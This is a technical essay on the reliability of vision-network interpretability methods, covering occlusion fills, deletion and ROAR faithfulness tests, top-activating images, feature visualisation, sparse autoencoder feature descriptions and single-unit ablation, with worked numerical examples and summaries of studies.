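Suppose that a network gives "Pomeranian" a probability of 0.90 when the dog has a Pomeranian's face and 0.30 when it has another breed's. The rest of the dog is visible, so the generator paints a Pomeranian's face in nine samples out of ten. The average output is $0.9 \times 0.90 + 0.1 \times 0.30 = 0.84$, and the face gets a value of 0.06. Swapping the face for another breed's would have given 0.60. The network still depends on the face just as much, but the map now measures how the output changes when the face is replaced with other pixels that are likely in that place, whereas a grey square is used to test what the network does without the face's pixels.

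Checking individual samples can show whether a low average value means the network ignores the patch. In the example, one sample in ten shows the full drop of 0.60, which the average hides.

Requiring realism also rules out some of the most useful interventions. An experimenter testing whether a classifier recognises boats or water would like to show it a boat without water. A boat on a lawn, for example, is less realistic than a boat on water but much more informative. A generator trained on ordinary photographs will tend to paint water around the boat, because that is where boats usually are.

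Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from text, using language models they had trained to classify sentences. Averaging over likely replacement words, the textual equivalent of generative infilling, often left accuracy more than 10 points lower than the best alternative. They treat low accuracy as a sign that the altered text is out of distribution, but that inference is doubtful because infilling can introduce new evidence as well as restore what was removed. For example, replacing "dreadful" with "wonderful" in a film review produces an ordinary sentence that deserves the opposite label.

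### Is any fill neutral?

A neutral fill would make the network respond as it does when it has no information about the patch. An ordinary classifier has no such response, because it was trained only on complete photographs. The choice of fill therefore determines what the patch is compared with, and an occlusion map can be faithful only to that comparison.

Training can teach a network how to respond to missing input. Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet with half the patches blacked out at random, which made its answers much more robust to removing patches. Hase and colleagues did something similar with text, adding a copy of each training example with the same label but most of the words removed. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points. Almost all the differences between the fills they retrained with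 also disappeared, presumably because the network had learned from data what a gap means. Retraining comes closest to providing a neutral fill, but only if people will use the retrained network, since an explanation of it may not hold for the original.

Deleting a transformer's tokens is the next option and requires no retraining, but it is not perfectly neutral either. A standard transformer is not trained on incomplete sets of tokens, and the positions of the remaining tokens still reveal the hole's outline. The hole may also be larger than intended. Jain and colleagues deleted every token that a removed region touched, so a 32-by-32-pixel square that does not line up with the token grid can remove a 48-by-48-pixel area, more than twice its size.

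For a standard convolutional network, the best available check is to repeat the map with several very different fills and see which class gains when the original class loses. Zeiler and Fergus's Pomeranian example does fairly well on the second part, because the new top label was "tennis ball" and a tennis ball was still visible in the photograph. A switch to "crossword puzzle" would have suggested that the square itself caused the change. The size of the drop for "Pomeranian" could still depend on the grey.

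### Deletion tests have the same fault

The usual faithfulness scores, including the insertion and deletion scores used to compare RISE with occlusion, also rely on covering pixels. A high insertion score is good, and a low deletion score is good because removing the most important pixels first should make the class probability drop sharply early on.

If the holes themselves lower the probability, every ranking of patches will look good. Jain and colleagues demonstrated this with a ResNet and a transformer. They removed the patches ranked highest by four LIME explanations: the network's own, one from a separately trained network with the same architecture, one from the other architecture, and a random one. On the ResNet, all four changed the answers at about the same rate. The masks learned by Fong and Vedaldi's method, here with a black fill, also did no better than random. On the transformer,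 the network's own explanation clearly did best, and the random one had little effect.

Occlusion has an advantage in the deletion test. If the test uses the same squares and fill as the map, its first step repeats the map's largest measurement, so no other ranking can produce a larger first drop. This holds even when the drop isn't caused by lost content. If a grey square on empty sky lowers the score because it looks like a window, the occlusion map will rank the sky highly, and the same drop will count in the map's favour in the deletion test. The advantage weakens after the first step, because single-patch drops do not determine how the score changes when several patches are covered together.

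Hase and colleagues found further evidence that unfamiliar inputs inflate an explanation's score. They searched for sets of words, between 5 and 50% of a text, that would keep a classifier confident after they removed the rest. On SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the best search found sets that left ordinary classifiers slightly more confident, on average, than the full text did. For classifiers trained on incomplete texts, the same search produced more trustworthy explanations but a worse score, with confidence falling by about 14 percentage points. Hase and colleagues explain that words that push confidence to an extreme are easier to find when the inputs are out of distribution.

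### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues responded to this problem in 2018 with a test called ROAR, short for remove and retrain. Its purpose is to make images with missing pixels familiar before anyone uses them to grade an explanation:

1. Black out some of the pixels in the training images.
2. Train new networks with the same architecture on the altered images.
3. Black out the pixels that an explanation ranks highest in the test images, and measure how much worse the new networks do.
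4. Compare the loss with the loss for other explanation methods. A larger loss means that the ranking found more of the information.

In an ordinary deletion test, performance can drop because information is missing or because the altered image is unfamiliar to the network, and the test cannot separate the two causes. Retraining reduces the second. After Jain and colleagues retrained their ResNet with missing patches, the deletion test distinguished the four kinds of explanation, which it had not done before, and the network's own explanation did best.

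According to Jain and colleagues, Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the main objection to retraining, which is that a result for the retrained network may not apply to the original. Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Hase and colleagues point out that ROAR evaluates large sets of explanations together, so it cannot assess the map for a single photograph.

The shape of a hole can also carry information. If the holes follow the outline of the object, a network trained on the masked images could learn to recognise a dog from a dog-shaped hole. A fill less conspicuous than black might help. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) lists noise as one way to remove pixels, citing the 2022 paper by Rong and colleagues that introduced the ROAD test. Noise avoids a uniform patch, but random pixels still produced missingness bias in Jain and colleagues' ResNet, so noise does not guarantee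 a fair score.

### When a different fill reverses the result

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) shows how easily deletion scores can mislead. Jia, Zhao and Li trained four networks to classify defects on silicon wafers from 64-by-64-pixel maps that mark which chips work and which have failed. They paired each network with an explanation method that suits its design. For ViT-Tiny, a vision transformer, they used attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights through all the layers to estimate how much each patch contributes. For the other three, they used Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of a late layer by their gradients and adds them up.

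With removed pixels set to zero, ViT-Tiny had a deletion score of 0.21 on average over three training runs, against 0.43 to 0.53 for the others. This could suggest that vision transformers are easier to explain. But Jia and colleagues then changed the explanation method and the fill, using one training run of each network and 198 wafers:

| Network and its own method | Own method, zero fill | Own method, blur fill | RISE, zero fill |
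|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| ResNet18 with attention modules, Grad-CAM | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.13 |

When all four networks used RISE, the gap almost vanished, so most of it came from the explanation methods. When Jia and colleagues blurred the pixels instead of zeroing them, ViT-Tiny fell from first place to third and the ResNet came first. Yet they had found that the ResNet's Grad-CAM maps showed nearly the same blob in the upper-left corner of every wafer, whatever the defect, so the maps that scored best under blur cannot explain much about individual images.

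Jia and colleagues prefer zero because it is the value of the background outside the wafer. They suggest that blurring a compact cluster of failed chips may leave enough of it for the network to recognise. This is a reasonable argument against blur, but zero is not an obvious choice either. Working chips have their own value, so setting a failed chip to zero makes a hole in the wafer. Replacing it with a working chip would answer the more natural question of what the network would have predicted if that chip had passed.

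RISE's excellent scores may partly reflect its own use of a zero fill. It had no such advantage on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of products and materials, such as metal nuts and carpets, that the networks had to label as good or defective. There RISE did worse on deletion than Grad-CAM for all three networks that used Grad-CAM. For the ResNet, RISE scored 0.89 and Grad-CAM 0.41. For DenseNet121, RISE scored 0.94, so the probability hardly fell until most of the image was gone. One possible reason is that scattered holes in a carpet look like damage, so removing pixels keeps adding evidence for "defective". Jia and colleagues did not test this explanation. They did try finer masks, which brought no consistent improvement, and they trained each network only once on these photographs.

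### Ten scores for the same map

Guo and colleagues graded 15 explanation methods, including their own, with ten different measures of faithfulness. For a ResNet on ImageNet, their figures put occlusion in these places:

| Measure | Place of occlusion among 15 methods |
|---|---|
| Deletion | 15th |
| Positive perturbation (remove the most important first, until the answer changes) | 15th |
| Insertion | 5th |
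| Negative perturbation (remove the least important first, until the answer changes) | 5th |
| Infidelity (do the map's values match the effects of random removals?) | 7th |

Occlusion came last on the test where it should have an advantage. But that advantage depends on the map and the test using matching squares, and Guo and colleagues made the occlusion map with a 50-pixel square, then removed pixels in batches of 3,136, whatever shape they formed. A large square also spreads high values well beyond the pixels that matter, so the first batches may include many pixels that have little effect. This spread matters less when the test starts with the least important pixels, which could explain why occlusion came fifth both times there.

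Guo and colleagues tested only one square size, and some competing methods had little chance to do well, so the ranking doesn't show how well occlusion works in general. LIME, for example, had only ten altered copies per explanation, compared with 1,000 in Jain and colleagues' experiments. On AG News, a collection of news articles, occlusion removed one word at a time and tied for the best average rank. Removing a single word is much more natural than removing a 50-pixel square.

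Guo and colleagues prove that a single map would be best under all ten measures if, for every collection of sets of patches, its values correlated as well as possible with the effects of removal. Their proof requires the map to put all sets of patches in the right order, but such a map does not always exist. Suppose that a class score is $\max(a,b) + \tfrac12 c$, where each region counts as 1 when visible and 0 when covered, so that $a$ and $b$ can replace each other. Covering $c$ lowers the score by 0.5 and covering $b$ alone does nothing, so $c$ must have a higher value than $b$. But covering $a$ and $b$ together lowers the score by 1, while covering $a$ and $c$ lowers it by only 0.5, so $b$ must have a higher value than $c$. No map can meet both conditions, so two tests that remove different combinations of regions can disagree about a map without either being wrong.

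## Do the images that activate a unit most show what it computes?

Because a projection depends so heavily on the photograph, most of what a grid of nine projections can reveal about a unit comes from the choice of photographs. Zeiler and Fergus had 50,000 photographs to choose from, so each grid shows about one in 5,600. Nine photographs of grass are not enough to establish that a unit detects grass, because they don't show whether it is also active for other grass or stays inactive when there is no grass. Morcos and Leavitt (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that such displays encourage people to assume, often without testing, that the examples represent the unit's behaviour.

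### Moderate activations and inhibition

Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 for each of 100 photographs of lawns, 4 for each of 5,000 other photographs with something green in them, and zero for the rest. The nine strongest photographs all show lawns, so a top-nine display would suggest that the unit detects grass. But the lawns contribute only 1,000 to the unit's total activation, while the other green photographs contribute 20,000, or about 95%, so "green" describes the unit better than "grass".

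Whether this matters depends on the layer above. If $h$ is the unit's activation, a unit above it that computes $\text{ReLU}(h-8)$ is active only for lawns, so "grass" is a good description of what it receives. A unit that computes $\text{ReLU}(h-2)$ also responds to the other green photographs. The same layer can contain both kinds of unit, and the top images don't show which kind is more common.

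Top images also reveal very little about inhibition. Suppose one unit measures grass, $g$, and another computes $\text{ReLU}(g-s)$, where $s$ measures sky. Both are most active for photographs full of grass with no sky, so their top nine images may be identical, and someone looking at them is unlikely to notice that the sky is missing. But for a photograph with $g=6$ and $s=5$, the first unit's activation is 6 and the second's is 1.

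Neuroscientists have the same problem with real neurons. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) studied neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys. It used a model of each neuron to predict the neuron's response to 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, then collected the photographs with the highest and lowest predicted responses. Many of these neurons fire steadily by default, and certain images suppress them. The study concludes that the most activating images alone would capture "only half of the encoding axis" of such neurons.

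The lower end of an artificial unit's range is harder to see because the ReLU outputs zero both for photographs that strongly inhibit the unit and for photographs that are irrelevant to it. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to rank the photographs by the unit's value before the ReLU.

### Units that respond to several things

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) defines polysemanticity as the tendency of neurons to respond to multiple seemingly unrelated things. A short list of top images can easily hide this. Suppose a unit's activation is between 8 and 12 for lemons and between 6 and 10 for yellow balloons, with hundreds of photographs of each. The top nine images will almost certainly all be of lemons, although a typical balloon activates the unit four fifths as strongly as a typical lemon.

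Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, tried to show all of a unit's meanings. They worked with feature visualisations, which are images synthesised by repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise a unit's activation. A single synthesised image tends to mix up the different things a unit responds to, so they first sorted photographs into groups:

1. For a class such as "bell pepper", take the roughly 1,300 training photographs with that label. For a hidden unit, take the 1,000 validation photographs or patches that activate it most, which is the top 2%.
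2. Describe each photograph by the activations it produces in one layer, and reduce these to two numbers that keep similar photographs close together.
3. Divide the photographs into clusters, ten for each class.
4. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster, and use the blurry result as the starting point for a synthesised image.

For "bell pepper", this produced separate images of a single red pepper, several red peppers, and green peppers on the plant. For "grocery store", it produced rows of fruit, a scene with a cashier, and a shopfront seen from the car park. Nguyen and colleagues report that units in every layer have several such facets, and that higher layers have more. The comparison between layers relies on looking at the images, because the clustering method returns as many clusters as the experimenter requests and so cannot count a unit's facets.

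Class units are also easy to interpret because the label explains what the facets have in common. A shopfront and a row of apples look unrelated until someone knows that the unit stands for "grocery store". A hidden unit has no label, so two clusters of images that activate it could be facets of one concept that nobody has thought of, or two separate things that happen to share a unit.

The synthesised images also show that strongly activating a class's unit does not guarantee that the network will choose that class. Several images were optimised to activate the "grocery store" unit, but the network classified two of them as "custard apple" and "fig" with more confidence than as "grocery store".

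### Random directions also give coherent images

Studying units one at a time assumes that single units are the right thing to study. Write $\varphi(x)$ for the list of activations that photograph $x$ produces in a layer. Ranking photographs by one unit means ranking them by one number in that list. An experimenter could also pick a random list of weights $v$, called a direction, and rank the photographs by the weighted sum

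$$v \cdot \varphi(x) = \sum_i v_i\,\varphi_i(x)$$

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues compared the top photographs for single units with those for random directions. The photographs shared recognisable themes in both cases, and they could not tell the two apart by how meaningful they looked. A coherent set of top images is therefore weak evidence that a unit has a special role.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a layer has two units and that the photographs form three tight groups:

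| Photographs | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | 0.8 × unit 1 + 0.6 × unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 3 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Flowers | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Cars | 0 | 3 | 1.8 |

The top images are all dogs for unit 1, all cars for unit 2, and all flowers for the mixture. About three quarters of the positive mixtures of the two units also put flowers first, so the weights 0.8 and 0.6 are not a special case. Each set of top images is coherent because the photographs form groups, so those furthest along any direction are probably neighbours of one another. In the table, unit 1 is nearly as active for flowers as for dogs, so "dog detector" would be a misleading name for it.

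In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues tested the claim about random directions with a measure that uses many more images. They assembled photographs in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, they marked the positions with the top 0.5% of its activations. They then calculated the intersection over union (IoU) of the marked area and each concept's labelled area, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU was above 0.04.

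They then applied a random rotation to the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, which replaces every unit with a mixture of all of them. The rotated layer contains the same information, and after they retrained the layers above it, accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 51.9% without the rotation. But the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Single units in this network therefore match human concepts better than random directions do, contrary to what the top images had suggested in 2013.

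In most of the examples that Zhou and colleagues printed, the top images for single units also looked better than those for the rotated directions. For heads, however, the top images for a rotated direction looked highly consistent, and its poor match appeared only when they measured it over the whole dataset. Anyone who relied on nine pictures could miss such a mismatch.

This test has limits too. An IoU of 0.04 means that the marked area and the concept overlap in only 4% of the area they cover together, so "detector" overstates the match. A rotated direction might also match a concept outside the 1,197. The measure also leaves out 99.5% of each unit's activations, including all the moderate ones.

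The choice of dataset also matters. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activated individual neurons in a language model. For one neuron, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described dated historical events, and those from novels followed a third pattern. The neurons they examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets, and random directions in the model's activation space also showed patterns that varied by dataset. These results come from text, but the explanation also fits images: each dataset covers only part of the possible inputs, and similar inputs lie close together. ImageNet has many dog classes, so a unit's top ImageNet photographs may show dogs partly because the dataset contains so many.

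### What a maximum reveals about the rest of a function

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) ask how much anyone could learn from a perfect feature visualisation. They treat a unit as a function $f$ that turns an image into a number between 0 and 1. They give a user the function's highest value $f_{\max}$, its lowest value $f_{\min}$, and one image that produces each. The user must then predict $f(x)$ for other images $x$.

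One strategy always works to some extent. If the user guesses the midpoint between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ for every image, the error can never exceed half the range:

$$\max_x \left|\,f(x) - \frac{f_{\max}+f_{\min}}{2}\,\right| \;\le\; \frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

This guess ignores the two images. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for many kinds of function, no way of using the images guarantees a better guess. For any rule the user follows, another function of the same kind has the same highest and lowest values at the same two images, but the rule's prediction for it is wrong somewhere by at least half the range.

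Two pixels with values between 0 and 1 are enough to see why. Take the function

$$f(x_1, x_2) = a\,x_1 + (1-a)\,x_2$$

where $a$ is an unknown number between 0 and 1. Whatever $a$ is, the function is lowest when both pixels are black and highest when both are white, with values of 0 and 1. Now make the first pixel white and the second black. The function's value is $a$, which could be 0.01 or 0.99. The two extreme images show that both pixels matter, but not whether one matters 99 times as much as the other.

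Geirhos and colleagues also considered an easier task, in which the user only has to say whether $f(x)$ is closer to the maximum or the minimum:

| What the user knows about the function | Can the user reliably predict its value? | Can the user tell which extreme is closer? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, trained or not | No | No |
| It is piecewise affine (made of flat pieces), monotonic or convex | No | No |
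| It cannot change faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant), with several inputs | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The proofs concern the worst case, showing that a misleading function exists but not that trained units are usually misleading. They also measure the largest error over every possible grid of pixels, nearly all of which would look like static to a person, so the typical error on photographs could be much smaller. The user in the theorem knows nothing else about the unit except the kind of function it computes, whereas a real researcher also knows the weights, the unit's layer and its activations for thousands of photographs.

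The result for weighted sums depends on the allowed images too. If the two-pixel images had to have a fixed length $\sqrt{x_1^2+x_2^2}$, the image with the largest weighted sum would have pixel values in the ratio $a$ to $1-a$, which would reveal $a$ exactly. Feature visualisation still wouldn't show everything a real network computes, because a ReLU network uses different weighted sums for different images, and the image that maximises the activation would reveal at most the weighted sum used for that image.

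The theorem is a good reason to reject the claim that an image with a very high activation is enough to explain a unit. Experiments are needed to find out how wrong the typical user of such images is.

### Synthesised images and photographs

Geirhos and colleagues also ran an experiment on Inception-V1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They synthesised an image for each class unit in the last layer and fed it back into the network. If the synthesised "cat" image shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats. In each layer they measured the similarity between two images' activations by rank correlation, and rescaled the results so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

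In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the synthesised images scored close to 0, meaning that a synthesised cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity increased in the last third, but Geirhos and colleagues point out that similar activations in late layers do not prove that the network reached them in the same way.

A low score in the earliest layers is a minor problem, because those layers respond to edges and colours, which two photographs of cats may not share. A low score in the middle layers is more worrying, because earlier work described their units as responding to parts of objects, which a good picture of a cat should contain. But the test used only class units and one way of synthesising images, so other methods might do better.

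Morcos and Leavitt recount an example by Ferenc Huszár of how different the image that activates a unit most can be from the images it normally responds to. In the example, a unit responds to random noise, like television static. Optimising an image to activate this unit may produce a plain grey square, because grey is the average of all the noise images and, under a bell-shaped distribution, also the most probable one. But when thousands of pixels vary independently, noise almost never comes close to plain grey.

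Deconvnet projections avoid these two problems because they start from real photographs. The network processes a top-activating photograph as it does any other photograph. If the dataset contained noise images, the top images for Huszár's unit would be noise. But a projection is itself a synthetic image, and it might not activate the unit it came from if it were fed back into the network.

The other objections apply fully to projections. We can learn nothing definite about moderate activations or inhibition from nine photographs at the top of the range, and the photographs may omit a unit's second meaning. The theorem's argument also applies, because if nothing else is known about a function, nine of its highest values constrain the rest no better than one does. Random directions are an even greater problem for projections than for photographs, since Mahendran and Vedaldi found that projecting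 from a random mixture of units gave nearly the same picture as projecting from one unit. So a grid for a random direction would probably contain nine photographs with a common theme, next to nine crisp projections that seem to confirm it.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its feature visualisations change completely but its accuracy barely changes. They cite later work that found top-activating photographs can be manipulated too, so using real photographs doesn't protect against a dishonest developer.

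### Describing features from their top images

If networks spread concepts over several units, it makes sense to look for meaningful directions instead of meaningful units. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions, called features, so that adding up only a few of them approximately reproduces the activations for any image. There can be thousands of features, so researchers often have another model describe them, usually from the images that activate each one most.

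Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, found a systematic error in such descriptions. They trained sparse autoencoders on the image encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3, two models that can describe pictures, and had each model describe a feature from the five images that activated it most. For a feature that apparently responded to branches, the description was "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". Birds often sit on branches, so they appeared in the top images even though the feature did not depend on birds.

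Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features whose two descriptions differed most on one measure. When they marked the active regions with a heatmap, InternVL3 described a background as an animal for 125 of the 300. When they covered everything outside the active regions, the number fell to 19. The error rate is probably lower for ordinary features, because these 300 were chosen for having descriptions that disagreed. Zeiler and Fergus hoped to avoid the same error when they used projections to identify grass behind assorted objects.

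To get the alternative description, Ferrando and colleagues gave the model a blank white image, added the feature's direction to the activations inside the encoder, and asked the model what it saw. They call this steering. To compare descriptions, they generated images from each one and calculated the AUROC, the probability that a generated image activates the feature more strongly than a randomly chosen photograph. Chance level is 0.5.

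| Basis of the description | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a blank image | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Top five images with heatmaps | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| Both together | 0.838 | 0.833 |

Top images were more useful than steering, despite their bias, and combining the two worked best. But this measure, AUROC, barely penalizes descriptions that leave something out. Suppose a feature is equally active for lemons and yellow balloons, each of which appears in 1% of photographs, and inactive for everything else. The description "lemons" misses half of what the feature responds to. A generated image of a lemon still activates the feature more than the 98% of photographs with neither object, and more than about half of the other 2%, so the AUROC is 0.99.

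Other recent studies also focus on the strongest activations. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) has a model look at a unit's top 20 of 50,000 images and judge whether the unit has one meaning or several, although it also checks whether the number of images affects the result. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) uses a score that measures how similar a feature's most activating images are to one another. In the example with dogs and flowers, this score would be excellent both for unit 1, whose top images are all dogs, and for the arbitrary mixture whose top images are all flowers. Such scores measure how coherent the strongest activations are, and give almost no evidence about whether the same description fits weaker ones.

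The location of a strong activation can also mislead. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, studied a vision transformer, in which attention can carry information between any two patches. A feature they named "Despair" was most active on a patch of bare floor, but spilled pills and a frowning face elsewhere in the image together caused the activation. They inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand and found that such mismatches were rare in the early layers and reached about 14% in layer 22.

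Han and colleagues checked this by inserting patches of the original image into a blank one. Patches ranked highly by an attribution method restored a feature's activation much better than patches where the feature had been most active. A mostly blank image is out of distribution, but both rankings were tested on such images. In a transformer, cropping an image around a feature's strongest activation may therefore remove what caused it. Cropping is safer in a convolutional network if the crop includes the whole region the unit can depend on.

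### Sampling the whole range

Geirhos and colleagues still recommend feature visualisation, but for exploration rather than confirmation, and always combined with other methods, including photographs from a dataset. Few methods are better for generating ideas than a top-nine display, which takes little effort to produce and often suggests something nobody would have guessed. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) similarly treats features as hypotheses to test by intervention.

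Adding photographs to synthesised images compensates for the synthesised images' unnatural appearance. But if the photographs also come from the top of the activation range, they still don't show what activates the unit moderately or inhibits it. Morcos and Leavitt recommend showing where the examples lie in the whole distribution, which addresses this problem directly.

An experimenter could test the feature map that Zeiler and Fergus associated with grass by recording its highest value before the ReLU, where inhibition is still visible, for each of the 50,000 photographs. They could then divide the range of values into ten bands of equal width, report how many photographs each band contains, and draw nine at random from each. The amount of grass should increase from band to band if the map responds to grass, whereas middle bands full of green cars and walls would mean that it responds to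 green. Repeating the test on a second dataset, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend, would show whether the pattern is specific to ImageNet.

The equal widths are important because ten bands with 5,000 photographs each would mix the rare, strong activations with thousands of weaker ones, and nine random draws would probably miss them. It also helps to write the description from half of the photographs and use it to predict the bands of the other half, because people are good at finding a theme in any nine pictures. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' study, both annotators found a pattern in 14% of the sets of ten sentences drawn at random.

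The middle bands may have no theme. That could mean the unit has several meanings, that it responds to something people have no word for, or that its moderate activations are noise that doesn't affect the next layer. More photographs may help test the first two possibilities, but testing the third requires changing the activations and measuring the effect on the network's output.

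## Does the most active unit drive the decision?

To compare a unit's activation with the network's output, Zeiler and Fergus took the layer 5 feature map with the strongest response to each of three photographs and projected it into pixel space. They then made two occlusion maps for each photograph, one for the feature map's total activation and one for the probability of the correct class.

| Photograph (correct label) | What the strongest map picks out | What the class probability depends on most |
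|---|---|---|
| A dog with a ball ("Pomeranian") | The dog's face | The dog's face |
| A car ("car wheel") | Text on the car | The wheel |
| Several objects, including a dog ("Afghan hound") | Faces | The dog |

The last two columns agree only for the Pomeranian. Someone who saw only the car's projection, which shows lettering, might conclude that the network recognises a car wheel by the lettering near it. In the third photograph, the strongest feature map picks out faces, but the probability fell when the square covered the dog. Zeiler and Fergus explain that the classifier uses multiple feature maps.

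Three photographs can't show how often such mismatches occur, especially if Zeiler and Fergus chose them for being instructive. In the car photograph, the wheel mattered most, but the text map may still have had a small effect on the answer. Covering the text doesn't isolate that effect, because it also hides paint and edges that other maps respond to. A direct test would switch off the text map and leave the pixels unchanged.

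### What the occlusion test validates

Zeiler and Fergus also used these photographs to defend their projections. When the square covered the region that appears in the projection, the feature map's activation fell sharply. They concluded that the projection "genuinely corresponds to the image structure that stimulates that feature map", and that the result validated their other projections.

The drop is good evidence about location because it comes from an intervention. If the projection had picked out the wrong part of the photograph, covering that part might have made little difference. The grey square can have effects of its own, but these are unlikely to explain a match in all three photographs.

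The drop is much weaker evidence about the pattern drawn at that location. Suppose one map responds to two dark spots on a light background and another to fluffy brown texture. Covering the dog's face lowers the activation of both. If both projections show the same crisp face, as Mahendran and Vedaldi's experiments suggest they might, the test appears to confirm that picture for both maps, even though they respond to different things. Testing the pattern requires changing part of what is at that location instead of hiding all of it, for example by smoothing the fur and leaving the eyes.

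Zeiler and Fergus came closer to this in another experiment. They covered only the left eye, the right eye or the nose in five photographs of dogs, and checked whether the features in a layer changed in the same way from dog to dog. In layer 5, their measure of disagreement was 0.067 to 0.079 for these parts, compared with 0.107 for random parts of the dog. Covering the same part of the face therefore changes the layer's features as a whole somewhat similarly across dogs, but the experiment did not test any single map or its projection.

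The validation argument also generalizes broadly from little evidence. Zeiler and Fergus tested one layer 5 map in each of three photographs, but extended the conclusion to projections from layers 2 to 5 and from earlier stages of training.

### Why a large activation can have a small effect

In the last layer of a classifier, each class score is a weighted sum of the activations below it. If unit $i$ has activation $h_i$ and weight $w_{ci}$ to class $c$, then

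$$s_c = \sum_i w_{ci}\,h_i + b_c$$

Setting the unit to zero lowers the score by $w_{ci}h_i$. In an invented version of the car example, a text unit has a high activation and a small weight, and a wheel unit has the reverse:

| Unit | Activation | Weight to "car wheel" | Loss of score when set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Wheel | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The text unit is five times as active, but the wheel unit has six times the effect.

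A unit can have a large effect on a score without affecting the decision, as a covered patch can. For example, a unit with equal weights to "car wheel" and the closest competing class raises both scores by the same amount.

The sizes of two units' activations are not comparable in general. Suppose an engineer multiplies a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divides its outgoing weights by 10. A ReLU turns ten times the input into ten times the output, so the unit becomes ten times as active on every image that activates it. Every class score stays the same, as long as no normalisation step follows. With a large enough factor, the engineer could make almost any unit the most active in its layer without changing any prediction.

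A unit in layer 5 is further from the output, so its effect also depends on the later layers. If the only unit above it computes $\text{ReLU}(h-12)$, an activation of 10 has no effect. In Zeiler and Fergus's dog experiment, the difference between facial parts and random parts had almost disappeared by layer 7, where the scores were about 0.069 and 0.073. They suggest that the upper layers may be distinguishing between breeds.

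Other units that support the same label can also make up for a missing one. Suppose "car wheel" leads its rival by 8 points and two wheel units contribute 6 points each to that lead. Removing either unit cuts the lead to 2 points and leaves the label unchanged, but removing both puts the rival ahead by 4. An experimenter who removes one unit at a time and looks only at the label would conclude that neither matters.

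### Removing one unit at a time

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether selective units matter more than others. A selective unit responds much more to one class than to the rest, so its top images tend to look convincing. If $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ its mean activation for all the other classes, the selectivity is

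$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

A unit with means of 9 and 1 has a selectivity of 0.8. Morcos and colleagues set units to zero and measured how much the network's loss on test images increased. They did this in a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet.

In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In the ResNet, selective feature maps mattered no more than the others. Morcos and colleagues warn that studying highly selective units, or the images that maximise a unit's activation,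 may be misleading.

This is strong evidence against assuming that a unit matters because it responds much more to one class than to others. It is weaker evidence about the size of an activation, because selectivity is a ratio, so means of 0.09 and 0.01 also give 0.8. The experiment also measured damage over all classes together, which can hide a large effect on a few of them.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) therefore measured the damage to each class separately in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. One of their networks was an AlexNet trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place. The images that most strongly activated one unit in its last convolutional layer contained beds. Removing that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for "youth hostel" and by 15 for "bedroom". With 365 classes, a loss of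 23 points in one class changes the average by 0.06 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy for at least one class by over 10 points.

With so many classes, the largest drop in accuracy for any one class might be partly due to chance. Zhou and colleagues checked this by removing random directions instead of single units. The largest drops were smaller, so single units do have a special role in this network.

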